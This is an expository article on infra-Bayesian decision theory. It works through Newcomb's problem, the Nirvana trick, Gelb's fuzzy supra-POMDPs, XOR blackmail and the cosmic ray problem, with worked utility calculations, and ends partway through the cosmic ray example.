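# Newcomb-like problems and updateless behaviour in infra-Bayesian agents

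## Newcomb's problem, policies and worst-case beliefs

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and choice for agents whose surroundings are too complicated for them to describe exactly. A conventional Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world and maximises expected utility. An infra-Bayesian agent uses partial descriptions, each a set of probability distributions, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. The theory grew out of research on AI alignment, where its purpose is to prove guarantees about learning algorithms. It is also useful in decision theory because it formalises problems in which something predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction.

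Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set out the theory in a series of posts on the LessWrong forum, starting with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in August 2020. By their own account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proofs and did the writing. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject dates Appel's reformulation of the theory of beliefs, *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs*, to April 2021. The original posts now carry a note that their notation is obsolete, and Kosoy and Appel recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers. This five-part exposition was published between May and December 2025, and its last part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, covers predictors. In 2026 another group of researchers built a first working implementation, a small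 reinforcement-learning agent that can handle Newcomb's problem and simple gambling tasks.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example of a choice that has been predicted in advance. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only Box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor, usually called Omega, has already predicted the agent's choice. Omega put $1 million in Box B if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and wants as much money as possible.

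| | Omega foresaw one-boxing | Omega foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes Box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act will cause. Its choice cannot change what Omega has already put in Box B, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever Box B contains. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both.

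An agent following evidential decision theory picks the act with the highest expected payoff, given that it performs that act. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz calculates these payoffs for an agent that is 95% confident the prediction is correct. They are 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreeing. In one argument for two-boxing, which Schwarz lays out, the agent has a friend who can see into Box B. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever Box B contained, so the agent may as well do so without hearing the advice. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Two-boxers answer that those people were lucky that Omega had put the million in Box B. They compare them to business-class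 passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but not because they fly business class.

Both sides evaluate the act at the moment of choice, but Omega responded to how the agent makes choices, which was already in place the day before. An agent that could have committed itself in advance, with Omega watching, would have committed to taking one box. Kosoy generalized this point in a March 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Classical agents would commit beforehand in such problems if they could, but their theories give them no way to do so, so they need what Kosoy called "some kind of an external crutch". An agent needs no crutch if, after any observation, it takes the action prescribed by the policy it judged best before observing anything. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless.

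### Actions and policies

An action is a single move, while a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might receive. The distinction is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem, because the agent observes nothing before it chooses and so has two actions and two policies. Suppose instead that the agent sees a red or a green light and then presses one of two buttons. It still has two actions, but it now has four policies, such as "left on red, right on green". If the light flashes three times and the agent presses a button after each flash, there are 14 sequences of observations it might have to act on, and so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies.

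Most of a policy covers situations that will never happen. An agent that sees red still has a policy for what it would do if it saw green, and a good enough predictor can react to that part of the policy too.

The policies are deterministic, but an agent can still randomise. Appel and Kosoy model this as the agent sending a string of digits to a random number generator in its environment and acting on the result. The generator may be biased, and a predictor may be able to read it, so this is more general than assuming that every agent has a private source of randomness that nothing else can observe.

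Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving feedback, usually represents the world as an environment. An environment is a function that takes the history of past actions and observations, plus the latest action, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The policy is not an input, so two policies that take the same action after the same history face the same probabilities for the next observation, even if they would act differently later.

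A predictor can violate this condition. Suppose that on Monday a predictor pays an agent $100 if it foresees that the agent will give $10 to charity on Tuesday, even if the agent hasn't been paid by then. Otherwise it pays nothing. On Monday morning, the policy of giving on Tuesday and the policy of keeping everything have the same empty history and the same action, which is to wait. The payment must have probability 1 for the giver and 0 for the keeper, but an environment cannot assign both because its probabilities depend only on the history and the latest action.

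The difficulty is not visible in the original form of Newcomb's problem, because the only observation, the sum received, comes after the only action. An ordinary environment can match the payoffs by delivering $1 million in response to one-boxing and $1,000 in response to two-boxing, and Gelb notes that the infra-Bayesian model of the problem is equivalent to this environment. Such an environment gets the causation wrong, however, because the action fills the box instead of the prediction. When an observation that depends on the prediction arrives before the predicted action, as on Monday in the charity example, an ordinary environment can't match even the payoffs.

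Gelb therefore defines a wider class of problems, there called "Newcombian" and here policy-dependent. Let H be the number of steps in one round, O the set of possible observations and Π the set of policies for H steps. A policy-dependent problem is a map

ν : Π × O^(<H) → ΔO

together with a score for every complete history. O^(<H) stands for the sequences of fewer than H observations, and ΔO for the probability distributions over O. Given the agent's whole policy and everything it has observed so far, ν returns the odds of the next observation. Past actions need no separate place among the inputs, because the policy and the observations determine them. An ordinary environment is the special case in which ν depends on the policy only through the actions taken up to that point.

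For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, ν assigns probability 1 to receiving $1 million under the one-boxing policy and probability 1 to receiving $1,000 under the two-boxing policy. The other two sums in the table never occur. For each policy, ν gives a probability distribution over complete histories, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected score. This optimum is the standard for judging any decision theory meant to handle problems with predictors.

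Gelb uses losses between 0 and 1, with an imagined adversary who tries to make the loss large. The figures below are all utilities, equal to 1 minus the loss, so 1 is the best outcome, 0 is the worst, and the adversary tries to make utility small. Sums of money map linearly onto the same scale.

### Uncertainty without a single probability

Someone outside the problem can easily write down ν, but an agent inside it would have to hold a belief about something that is modelling the agent. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy argued that if an agent's surroundings contain a predictor of the agent, the agent cannot predict those surroundings exactly without circularity, because if it were told what it was going to do, it might do the opposite. Limited computing power causes a problem even without a predictor. An agent has to work with many hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler than the agent, but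 the real world contains the agent and perhaps others at least as complex. Learning theorists call this setting non-realizable, meaning that the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses. Bayesian methods lose their usual guarantees there, because an agent with only simple hypotheses is in effect wrongly certain that the world is simple.

The infra-Bayesian remedy is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, in an infinite sequence of bits, every second bit might be 0 while the others follow no pattern that the agent could compute. The agent can represent what it knows as the set of all probability distributions that make every second bit 0 with certainty, whatever probabilities they give the other bits. Averaging over the set would yield a single distribution with definite odds even for the bits about which the agent knows nothing. Economists call this kind of uncertainty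 Knightian, after Frank Knight. The older field of imprecise probability already represented it by sets of distributions, and Kosoy credits that field with the basic idea. When there are only two possible outcomes, such a set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

A set of distributions can give each policy several expected utilities, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between policies. The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest of its expected utilities across the set. Infra-Bayesian decision theory (IBDT) selects the policy with the highest worst-case value.

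A variant of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn puzzle illustrates the rule. An urn holds 100 balls. Forty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A winning bet has utility 1 and a losing bet 0.

| Bet | Expected utility across the set | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Black | 0 to 0.6 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Black or yellow | 0.6 | 0.6 |

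The agent bets on red when the alternative is black, and on "black or yellow" when the alternative is "red or yellow". No single probability distribution produces both choices. A Bayesian who strictly prefers red to black must assign black a probability below 0.4. That puts yellow above 0.2 and "red or yellow" above 0.6, so the Bayesian would choose "red or yellow" in the second case. If the urn in fact holds sixty black balls, the agent's cautious bet on red gives up 0.2 of expected utility compared with betting on black.

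The minimum is over expected utilities, not outcomes. Any of the four bets can lose, so scoring each by its worst outcome would give all of them 0 and leave no way to choose between them.

Appel and Kosoy use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst member of the set. Like "adversary", the name is shorthand for the minimum in the formula and doesn't imply that anyone in the world is hostile. If the truth lies in the set, the rule guarantees that the agent's expected utility is at least the worst-case value, and it is often higher.

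An agent of this kind can hold several sets, each a separate hypothesis, and weight them with ordinary probabilities. The adversary chooses within each hypothesis, and the agent averages the resulting worst-case values. This prevents the possibility of a meteor strike from paralysing the agent, as it would if the agent put every conceivable disaster into one set. Suppose two policies have worst-case values of 0.6 and 0.4 under a normal hypothesis, and the agent gives 5% probability to a further hypothesis under which every policy gets 0. The values become 0.57 and 0.38, so the order is unchanged, as it would be with any added hypothesis under which the agent's choice makes no difference.

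### A-measures and belief functions

Sets of probability distributions are enough for choosing a policy once, at the start, but not for an agent that wants to revise its beliefs as observations come in and still act on its original plan. Suppose one distribution in the set gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. If the agent rescales each to a total of 1 after the observation, it loses the fifty-fold difference between them. It also loses the expected utility under each distribution from the branches that did not happen, which can affect which distribution is the worst case.

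Appel and Kosoy therefore replace each distribution with a pair (m, b), which they call an affine measure, or a-measure. The first part, m, is a measure over histories: it assigns weights as a probability distribution does, but the weights need not add up to 1. The second part, b, is a number of at least 0 that records utility already guaranteed. If U is the utility function and m(U) is the sum of each history's weight times its utility, then

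value of (m, b) = m(U) + b.

An ordinary probability distribution is the case where the weights add up to 1 and b is 0. If instead m gives weight 0.3 to a history of utility 1 and weight 0.2 to a history of utility 0.5, with b = 0.25, the value is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.65. If a pair's weights add up to only 0.01 and its b is 0.4, its value lies between 0.40 and 0.41 whatever the agent does from here on. The pair may well be the worst case and yet give the agent very little reason to prefer one action to another.

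A belief function Θ assigns to each policy π the set Θ(π) of a-measures that the agent considers possible if it follows π. The worst-case value of the policy is then

V(π) = the minimum, over pairs (m, b) in Θ(π), of m(U) + b,

and IBDT picks the policy with the largest V(π).

Appel and Kosoy object to replacing belief functions with sets of environments, which might seem simpler, because two sets can differ in ways that make no difference to any policy. Suppose a set contains one environment that always produces outcome 0 and one that always produces outcome 1, and a third is added that produces outcome 0 after action 0 and outcome 1 after action 1. Whichever action a policy takes, the third environment behaves exactly like one of the first two, so adding it doesn't change what could happen under any policy. A belief function records only this information, so it is the same with or without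 the third environment. It also takes the whole policy as its input, as ν does, and its definition does not require the set Θ(π) to come from environments that ignore what π would do in other situations.

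## Representing a predictor as a set of environments

A set of ordinary environments can behave as if it depended on the agent's whole policy, even though no single ordinary environment can. Under the worst-case rule, the agent first chooses a policy, and then an adversary who knows it picks the environment from the set that is worst for that policy. Two policies that choose the same action today can therefore face different environments today. In 2020 Appel and Kosoy used this dependence to bring predictors into the theory, and called the method the Nirvana trick.

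### One environment for every possible prediction

The construction turns a policy-dependent problem, given by the map ν, into a set of environments in three steps.

1. List every policy π′ that the agent might have.
2. For each π′, make an environment that assumes π′ is the agent's policy. As long as the agent acts as π′ prescribes, the environment produces observations with the probabilities that ν gives for π′. This π′ is the environment's hard-coded policy.
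3. Add a rule to each environment: if the agent takes an action that π′ does not prescribe, the history ends in the contradiction outcome. This counts as the best possible outcome, on the grounds that the agent has reached a situation that cannot exist.

Hard-coding a policy into ν gives an ordinary environment. Because that policy never changes, the probability of the next observation depends only on the history and the latest action. In the same way, fixing x at each of its possible values turns a function f(x, y) into a family of functions of y alone. The family of environments can be large. For the agent that sees three red or green flashes, it would contain 16,384 environments, one for each of the agent's policies, although the single function ν describes them all.

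Newcomb's problem with a perfect Omega needs only two.

| | Environment that assumes one-boxing | Environment that assumes two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes Box B | $1,000,000 | contradiction |
| Agent takes both boxes | contradiction | $1,000 |

The usual payoff table for Newcomb's problem has $0 and $1,001,000 where this one has contradictions. With those payoffs restored, an agent following the worst-case rule would two-box, since the lowest payoff from two-boxing is $1,000 and the lowest from one-boxing is $0. Pessimism alone therefore does not lead to one-boxing.

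A wrong prediction leads to a contradiction, which gives the agent the best possible outcome, so the adversary can do no better than predict correctly. A one-boxer therefore gets $1 million and a two-boxer gets $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

This argument depends on the order of the choices. If the adversary picked the environment first and the agent could respond to it, the agent would take both boxes in the environment that assumes one-boxing and one box in the environment that assumes two-boxing, and would reach a contradiction each time.

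An agent built this way has no reason to seek contradictions instead of money. Whichever policy π it adopts, one environment in the set has π as its hard-coded policy. The agent cannot contradict that environment, and its expected utility there is exactly what ν gives for π. The worst-case value of a policy therefore cannot exceed the policy's true expected utility in the problem.

The agent's worst-case value over the set of environments can be lower than its value under a correct prediction. The two are equal only if no mistaken prediction would leave the agent worse off than the correct one. They differ, for instance, when a mistaken prediction keeps the agent out of every situation in which it would have acted differently from the prediction.

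### States, transitions and missing mass

Gelb's 2025 version puts the same idea in a form better suited to learning theory. It builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model in reinforcement learning. In a POMDP, the agent receives observations that may reveal only part of the world's current state. That state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state.

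Gelb makes two changes. First, an action in a given state leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state, and the adversary chooses one. Second, the weights in each distribution may add up to less than 1. Gelb calls an assignment of weights with a total of at most 1 a contribution, and calls the resulting model a fuzzy supra-POMDP.

Gelb interprets the missing weight, or missing mass, as the probability of a logical contradiction. How it counts towards the score follows from the arithmetic. Let m be a contribution over histories, |m| its total weight, and m(U) the sum of each history's weight times its utility. The expected loss is the sum of each weight times 1 minus the utility, which comes to |m| − m(U). Converting the loss back to utility gives

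value of m = 1 − (|m| − m(U)) = m(U) + (1 − |m|).

Missing mass therefore counts as utility 1. A contribution is an a-measure in another notation, with b equal to the missing mass.

If a set that Gelb uses includes a contribution, it also includes every contribution that can be made from it by removing weight. These additions do not change the worst case, because removing weight replaces an outcome of utility at most 1 with one of exactly 1. The sets are called "fuzzy" because a probability distribution can belong to one to a degree. If the set contains the distribution scaled down to 30% of its weight, but no larger share of it, the degree is 0.3.

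Earlier in the exposition, Gelb shows that *crisp supra decision processes*, in which every set consists of full probability distributions, are equivalent to sets of ordinary environments. Contradictions appear only when the total probability can fall below 1.

Gelb translates a policy-dependent problem into a fuzzy supra-POMDP by making each state a pair (π′, o), where π′ is the hard-coded policy and o is the sequence of observations so far in the current episode. The agent sees only the latest observation, so it cannot read π′ from the state.

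At the start, o is empty and π′ is completely ambiguous. The initial set includes every probability distribution over policies, so the adversary may start the episode with any hard-coded policy. This is a weaker assumption than treating all policies as equally likely. What happens next depends on the agent's action a.

- **The action matches.** If a is what π′ prescribes after o, the hard-coded policy stays the same. The next observation is q with probability ν(π′, o)(q), and the new state is (π′, oq).
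- **The action contradicts.** If π′ prescribes something else after o, the next state has no weight at all. All the mass on that branch disappears and the process stops there.
- **The episode ends.** After the last observation, any action returns the process to the start, again with complete ambiguity about the policy. The adversary can then hard-code a different policy for the next episode.

The adversary's full plan, which Gelb calls a copolicy, selects a permitted contribution after every history of states and actions. Within one episode, only the initial selection matters. After a matching action, the adversary can follow ν or throw away mass, and throwing away mass never lowers the agent's score. After a contradiction, there is nothing left to select. Randomising over hard-coded policies does not help the adversary either, because the resulting score is an average of the scores for the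 individual policies and cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

For a single episode, the worst-case value of a policy π is therefore the minimum, over all hard-coded policies π′, of

Σ ν(h | π′) · U(h) + the probability that π contradicts π′.

Here ν(h | π′) is the probability of the complete history h under policy π′, and the sum covers only the histories in which π would have taken the same actions as π′.

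### Newcomb's problem, calculated

Gelb gives utility 1 to $1 million and utility 0 to $1,000, the only sums that occur under a perfect Omega. From the state with one-boxing as its hard-coded policy, one-boxing leads to $1 million with certainty. From the state with two-boxing hard-coded, two-boxing leads to $1,000 with certainty. In either state, the other action removes all the mass.

| Agent's policy | One-boxing hard-coded | Two-boxing hard-coded | Worst-case value |
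|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1 | 1 (all mass missing) | 1 |
| Two-box | 1 (all mass missing) | 0 | 0 |

The agent one-boxes. The top row contains a tie because a million dollars and a contradiction both have utility 1, so mispredicting a one-boxer makes no difference to the adversary. Such ties are harmless because the worst-case value is the same whichever environment the adversary picks.

The construction also covers an Omega that makes mistakes, provided one keeps the hard-coded policy separate from Omega's forecast. If Omega is right 95% of the time, Box B is full with probability 0.95 in the environment whose hard-coded policy is one-boxing and 0.05 in the one whose hard-coded policy is two-boxing. An agent that follows the hard-coded policy then has the same expected payoff as in the evidential calculation. A contradiction arises only when the agent departs from the hard-coded policy.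 If Omega is wrong about a one-boxer and leaves the box empty, there is no contradiction, because the agent has still followed that policy and ν already includes Omega's errors.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tried an imperfect predictor on their small working agent. They put $1 in the transparent box and, if the predictor expected one-boxing, $10 in the opaque one. Their agent can randomise, taking one box with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent receives $10 whenever the prediction is one-boxing and another $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its expected reward is

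10q + (1 − p).

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes this by 10(2α − 1) − 1 = 20α − 11, which is positive when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it.

These simulations do not test hard-coding, because Aryal and colleagues let the agent's set of a-measures depend directly on its policy, as a belief function may, so their model has no contradictions to score. They also gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. The result confirms that an agent that evaluates whole policies picks the right one when it already has a correct model of the predictor.

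### XOR blackmail

In the calculation for a perfect Omega, each branch keeps all or none of its mass. In XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", a wrong prediction removes only part of the mass.

A homeowner's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the homeowner perfectly. The blackmailer considers sending a letter which states that exactly one of the following is true:

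- there are no termites, and the homeowner will pay the blackmailer $1,000;
- there are termites, and the homeowner will not pay.

The blackmailer sends the letter if and only if it is truthful. So a homeowner whose policy is to pay receives it only when there are no termites, and one whose policy is to refuse receives it only when there are termites.

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
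| Policy of paying | Letter arrives, homeowner loses $1,000 | No letter, homeowner loses $1 million |
| Policy of refusing | No letter, homeowner loses nothing | Letter arrives, homeowner loses $1 million |

The homeowner's policy affects when the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites, which infest 1% of houses in either case. Homeowners who pay therefore lose $1,000 in 99% of cases without reducing their risk of termites. Evidential decision theory nevertheless recommends paying once the letter arrives, because all recipients who pay are free of termites and all who refuse have them.

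The letter arrives before the predicted action, like Monday's payment in the charity example. It arrives with probability 0.99 for a payer and 0.01 for a refuser, so no single ordinary environment can represent the problem.

Gelb assigns utility 1 to losing nothing, 0.999 to losing $1,000 and 0 to losing $1 million. If the prediction is correct, paying has an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98901 and refusing has 0.99. The worst-case calculation must also include the two possible mispredictions.

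| Homeowner's policy | Hard-coded policy | Letter arrives | No letter | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | 0.99 × 0.999 | 0.01 × 0 | 0.98901 |
| Pay | Refuse | 0.01 missing, counts as 0.01 | 0.99 × 1 | 1 |
| Refuse | Pay | 0.99 missing, counts as 0.99 | 0.01 × 0 | 0.99 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0.01 × 0 | 0.99 × 1 | 0.99 |

Only branches with a letter can lose mass. Without a letter, the agent faces no demand, so a payer and a refuser do the same thing and neither can contradict the hard-coded policy.

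Suppose the homeowner would pay but the environment encodes a prediction of refusal. In 99% of cases there are no termites, no letter arrives and the homeowner loses nothing. In the remaining 1% a letter arrives, the homeowner pays, and that 0.01 of mass disappears. The total score is 1, so the adversary prefers to predict the payer correctly, which lowers the score to 0.98901.

If the homeowner would refuse to pay but the environment encodes a prediction of payment, a letter arrives with probability 0.99, and the refusal removes all of that probability mass. The remaining 0.01 is the case with termites and no letter. The score is 0.99, the same as under correct prediction, so the adversary gains nothing from the wrong prediction.

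The worst-case values are therefore 0.98901 for paying and 0.99 for refusing, so the agent refuses. The difference of 0.00099 is worth $990, the expected cost of paying $1,000 in 99% of cases.

Treating the contradictory branch as impossible and rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 1, as one does when conditioning a probability distribution, would reverse the decision in this problem. A refuser in the environment that assumes payment would be left only with the branch in which there are termites, which would have a utility of 0 after rescaling. Refusing would then have a worst-case value of 0, while paying would still have a value of 0.98901, so the agent would pay the blackmailer.

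### How good the contradiction outcome must be

Both calculations assign utility 1 to a contradiction. In XOR blackmail, even a slightly lower utility can make the agent pay. If a contradiction has utility c, the worst-case value of refusing is at most 0.99c. Refusing beats paying, which has value 0.98901, only if c exceeds 0.999. If c were 0.9, the agent would pay.

Appel and Kosoy considered two values for the contradiction outcome: a reward of 1 at every step from then on, where 1 is the highest reward available, or an infinite reward. The purpose of the reward is to deter the adversary from mispredicting, so it has to outweigh whatever harm the misprediction does to the agent. Suppose a correct prediction gives a policy a utility of v. A misprediction leads to a contradiction with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent with an average utility of u. If a contradiction counts as 1,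 the adversary has no reason to mispredict as long as

p + (1 − p)u ≥ v.

This condition can fail when p is small. Suppose an employer correctly predicts how applicants will behave. It offers a job worth 0.9 to those who will take a training course and would return a lost wallet if they found one, and a job worth 0.2 to everyone else. The course comes first and costs 0.05. The applicant then has a 1% chance of finding a wallet, whose contents have negligible value. The best policy, taking the course and returning any wallet found, is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85.

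The adversary can instead hard-code the policy of taking the course but keeping the wallet. In 99% of cases the applicant finds no wallet, cannot contradict the prediction, and gets 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. In the other 1% the applicant returns the wallet and contradicts the prediction, which is worth 1. The expected utility is 0.99 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.1585. Skipping the course guarantees 0.2, so the agent skips it and gives up a policy worth 0.85. It would choose correctly if the chance of finding a wallet were above about 6%.

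An infinite reward solves this problem. Any probability of receiving it above zero, even 1%, gives the misprediction infinite value, so the adversary has to predict the applicant correctly and the agent takes the course. If the probability is exactly zero, the reward makes no difference because the agent never receives it.

Delay can also weaken a finite reward, because agents that plan over a long future usually discount later steps. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 50 steps makes up only about 0.5% of the total. A reward of 1 per step that begins after step 50 can therefore offset very little harm. Gelb's version is less exposed to this because a branch that loses its mass drops out of the score entirely, including the poor results from before the contradiction.

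Appel and Kosoy first developed the infinite version in detail because it can represent more problems, but it complicates the mathematics in several places. Randomised policies are one example. An agent that tosses a fair coin in Newcomb's problem has a 50% chance of contradicting either hard-coded policy. If contradictions are infinitely good, its worst-case value is infinite and it beats the one-boxer. This is one reason Appel and Kosoy allow only deterministic policies. If the reward for a contradiction is 1, the one-boxer does better, with a worst-case value of 1 compared with 0.5 for the coin-tosser.

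Infinite rewards also need extra rules, which Appel and Kosoy set out in a post that Appel later called "somewhat embarrassing". They require that, for every policy, the set includes at least one a-measure with no chance of a contradiction. Without this rule, an agent could ignore everything else in pursuit of an infinite reward that never comes. When the agent updates on an observation, the number b in an a-measure takes in the utility of branches that did not happen, so a contradiction in one of those branches would make b infinite. Appel and Kosoy therefore discard the affected a-measures before updating. To combine several hypotheses into a prior, they remove the contradictions, average the hypotheses, and then put the contradictions back.

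The finite version avoids most of this machinery because every score stays between 0 and 1, but it covers fewer problems, as the wallet example shows for a single episode. Repetition reduces this disadvantage. If the adversary assumed in every episode that the applicant would keep the wallet, an applicant with a 1% chance of finding one each time would have about a 95% chance of refuting the assumption at least once in 300 episodes.

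## Why a contradicted prediction counts as the best outcome

The infra-Bayesian models of Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail score a contradicted prediction as the best possible outcome, although neither story rewards the agent for contradicting a prediction. In XOR blackmail, this score must exceed 0.999, or the homeowner pays the blackmailer. One could reasonably object that the reward is arbitrary and that Appel and Kosoy set its size to get the decisions they wanted.

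Appel replied in 2021 that nobody has to add the reward. It appears by itself if the agent starts with a belief about the whole world, including itself, and conditions that belief on its own action.

### Conditioning a set of distributions

Unlike a belief function, a belief about the whole world does not take the agent's policy as input. It is a set of probability distributions over complete histories, and the agent's actions are among the events in those histories. To find out what would follow from going left, the agent has to condition on the event that it goes left, as evidential decision theory does with a single distribution.

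To condition a single distribution on an event E, the agent removes all the weight from histories outside E and then rescales what is left to a total of 1. If it only wants to rank its options after E, it can skip the rescaling, because rescaling multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same number.

In a set of distributions, rescaling each member separately would hide which ones predicted E well, so Appel leaves the rescaling out. The agent then needs a value for the weight it has removed. If a distribution gives E probability p, an option has expected utility u within E, and removed weight counts as c, the option's value under that distribution is

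pu + (1 − p)c.

Suppose one distribution gave E a probability of 0.2 and another gave it 0.8. Option A has an expected utility of 0.8 under the first distribution and 0.3 under the second, and option B has the reverse. The second distribution predicted E better, so the agent has reason to choose B.

| Treatment of the removed weight | Option A (first, second) | Option B (first, second) | Choice |
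|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as 0 | 0.16, 0.24 | 0.06, 0.64 | A |
| Counts as 1 | 0.96, 0.44 | 0.86, 0.84 | B |
| Each distribution rescaled to 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.8 | tie |

If removed weight counts as 0, every option scores at most 0.2 under the first distribution. The worse predictor then gives the worst case for both options, and the agent picks A. If removed weight counts as 1, every option scores at least 0.8 under the first distribution. The better predictor then gives the worst case for both options, and the agent picks B. Rescaling each distribution separately produces a tie between A and B, as if E were not evidence.

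With c = 1, the formula becomes 1 − p(1 − u). The value falls short of 1 by the probability of E times the expected loss within E, so a distribution that gives E a low probability can still be the worst case if the expected loss there is large enough. For example, if one distribution has p = 1 and u = 0.8, and another has p = 0.3 and u = 0.1, the values are 0.8 and 0.73, so the second is the worst case.

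Economists faced the same choice long before anyone applied it to predictors. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) looked for ways to revise beliefs that no single distribution can express. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains that in their approach, an agent comparing two options after an event E imagines that both would have led to the same fixed outcome if E had not happened. That outcome cancels out for an agent that maximises expected utility, but it can change the ranking for one that looks at the worst case over a set of distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured the best prize as the fixed outcome and considered this pessimistic, because the agent is then disappointed that E occurred. For a certain class of agents, their rule amounts to maximum likelihood, which keeps only the distributions that gave E the highest probability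 and updates those by Bayes' rule.

Pires defends the rival rule in the last row of the table, which is to update every distribution. Pires concedes that this can seem extreme, since the agent keeps using distributions that gave what happened a very small probability, but thinks a cautious agent should not reject a distribution until it is sure the distribution is wrong. So the value 1 has an independent precedent, though not all economists have accepted it.

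Appel uses the value 1 only for the agent's own choices. When the agent conditions on an observation, such as the result of a coin toss, the excluded branches keep the utility they would have had. But once the agent has decided on an action, it no longer cares what would have happened if it had decided on another.

### The worst case of an empty set

Removing members from a set raises its worst-case value or leaves it unchanged. If the agent removes every member, it has ruled out every possibility, which is a contradiction. The worst-case value of two merged sets is the lower of their two worst-case values, and merging any set with the empty set leaves that set unchanged. The empty set's worst-case value must therefore be at least as high as that of every other set.

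A contradicted prediction gets the best possible value, which is infinity on a scale with no upper limit and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Appel and Kosoy considered both kinds of reward in 2020. Appel later concluded that the infinite version needed so many special rules because the two researchers had combined an infinite reward with a theory whose utilities ran from 0 to 1.

Suppose now that the agent conditions on E by leaving every history in E as it is and replacing every other history with a contradiction. On the scale from 0 to 1, this turns an a-measure (m, b) into

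(m restricted to E, b + the weight m gave to histories outside E).

This is the same as conditioning with the value 1. The weight outside E is the missing mass in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, where it also counts as utility 1.

In Newcomb's problem, the belief about the whole world contains one distribution in which the agent certainly one-boxes and gets $1 million, and another in which it certainly two-boxes and gets $1,000. Conditioning on either action leaves the matching distribution intact and turns the other into a contradiction. The values are the same as with hard-coded policies, so the agent again takes one box. Hard-coding the policy required a separate rule for actions that contradict the prediction, but here that rule is part of the definition of conditioning on an action.

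A contradiction also gets a high value because the agent ranks policies by their worst case, which is a minimum. An agent that ranked policies by their best case would have to give a contradiction the lowest value on the scale, because that is the maximum over an empty set. That agent would also take one box. Using the worst-case rule while giving contradictions the lowest value does not work, because the adversary could then mispredict either choice and give both the lowest score.

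### The cosmic ray problem

Evidential decision theory has a well-known difficulty because it conditions on the agent's own action. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disrupt it. Given that it takes the best action, something has probably gone wrong with it, and it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The best action therefore looks bad, so the agent avoids it, as it expected to. Soares and Fallenstein trace the error to a spurious correlation. The conditional distribution describes what might cause the agent to take the action, not what the action would lead to. If the agent is completely certain that it won't take an action, the expectation conditional on that action is undefined.

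In Appel's numerical version of the problem, going left has utility 0.4 and going right 0.5, but if a cosmic ray strikes, the utility is 0 in either direction. The agent gives probability 0.999 to going left with no ray, and 0.001 to going right because of a ray. An evidential agent computes an expected utility of 0.4 for left and 0 for right, so it goes left.

An infra-Bayesian agent's decision depends on how the modeller expresses the problem as a set of distributions. The simplest set contains only the distribution just described. After the agent conditions with the value 1, going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006 and going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999, so it goes right.

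That is the better path, but the agent chooses it for a different reason. The single distribution gives no weight to going right without a ray, so the utility of 0.5 never enters the calculation. The agent would still value going right at 0.999 even if the path led over a cliff. Appel gives the example of an agent that launches nuclear weapons because it was confident that it wouldn't.

A second encoding uses two distributions. In one, the agent certainly goes left and no ray strikes. In the other, it certainly goes right and a ray strikes. Conditioning on left gives 0.4 and 1, with a worst case of 0.4. Conditioning on right gives 1 and 0, with a worst case of 0. The agent correctly goes left, because in this model going right does cause the cosmic rays.

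The third encoding again has one distribution for an agent that sets out to go left and a second for an agent that sets out to go right, but now a ray is a rare accident that reverses the agent's direction with probability 0.001. Conditioning on left gives 0.4006 under the first distribution and 0.999 under the second. Conditioning on right gives 0.999 under the first and 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 under the second.

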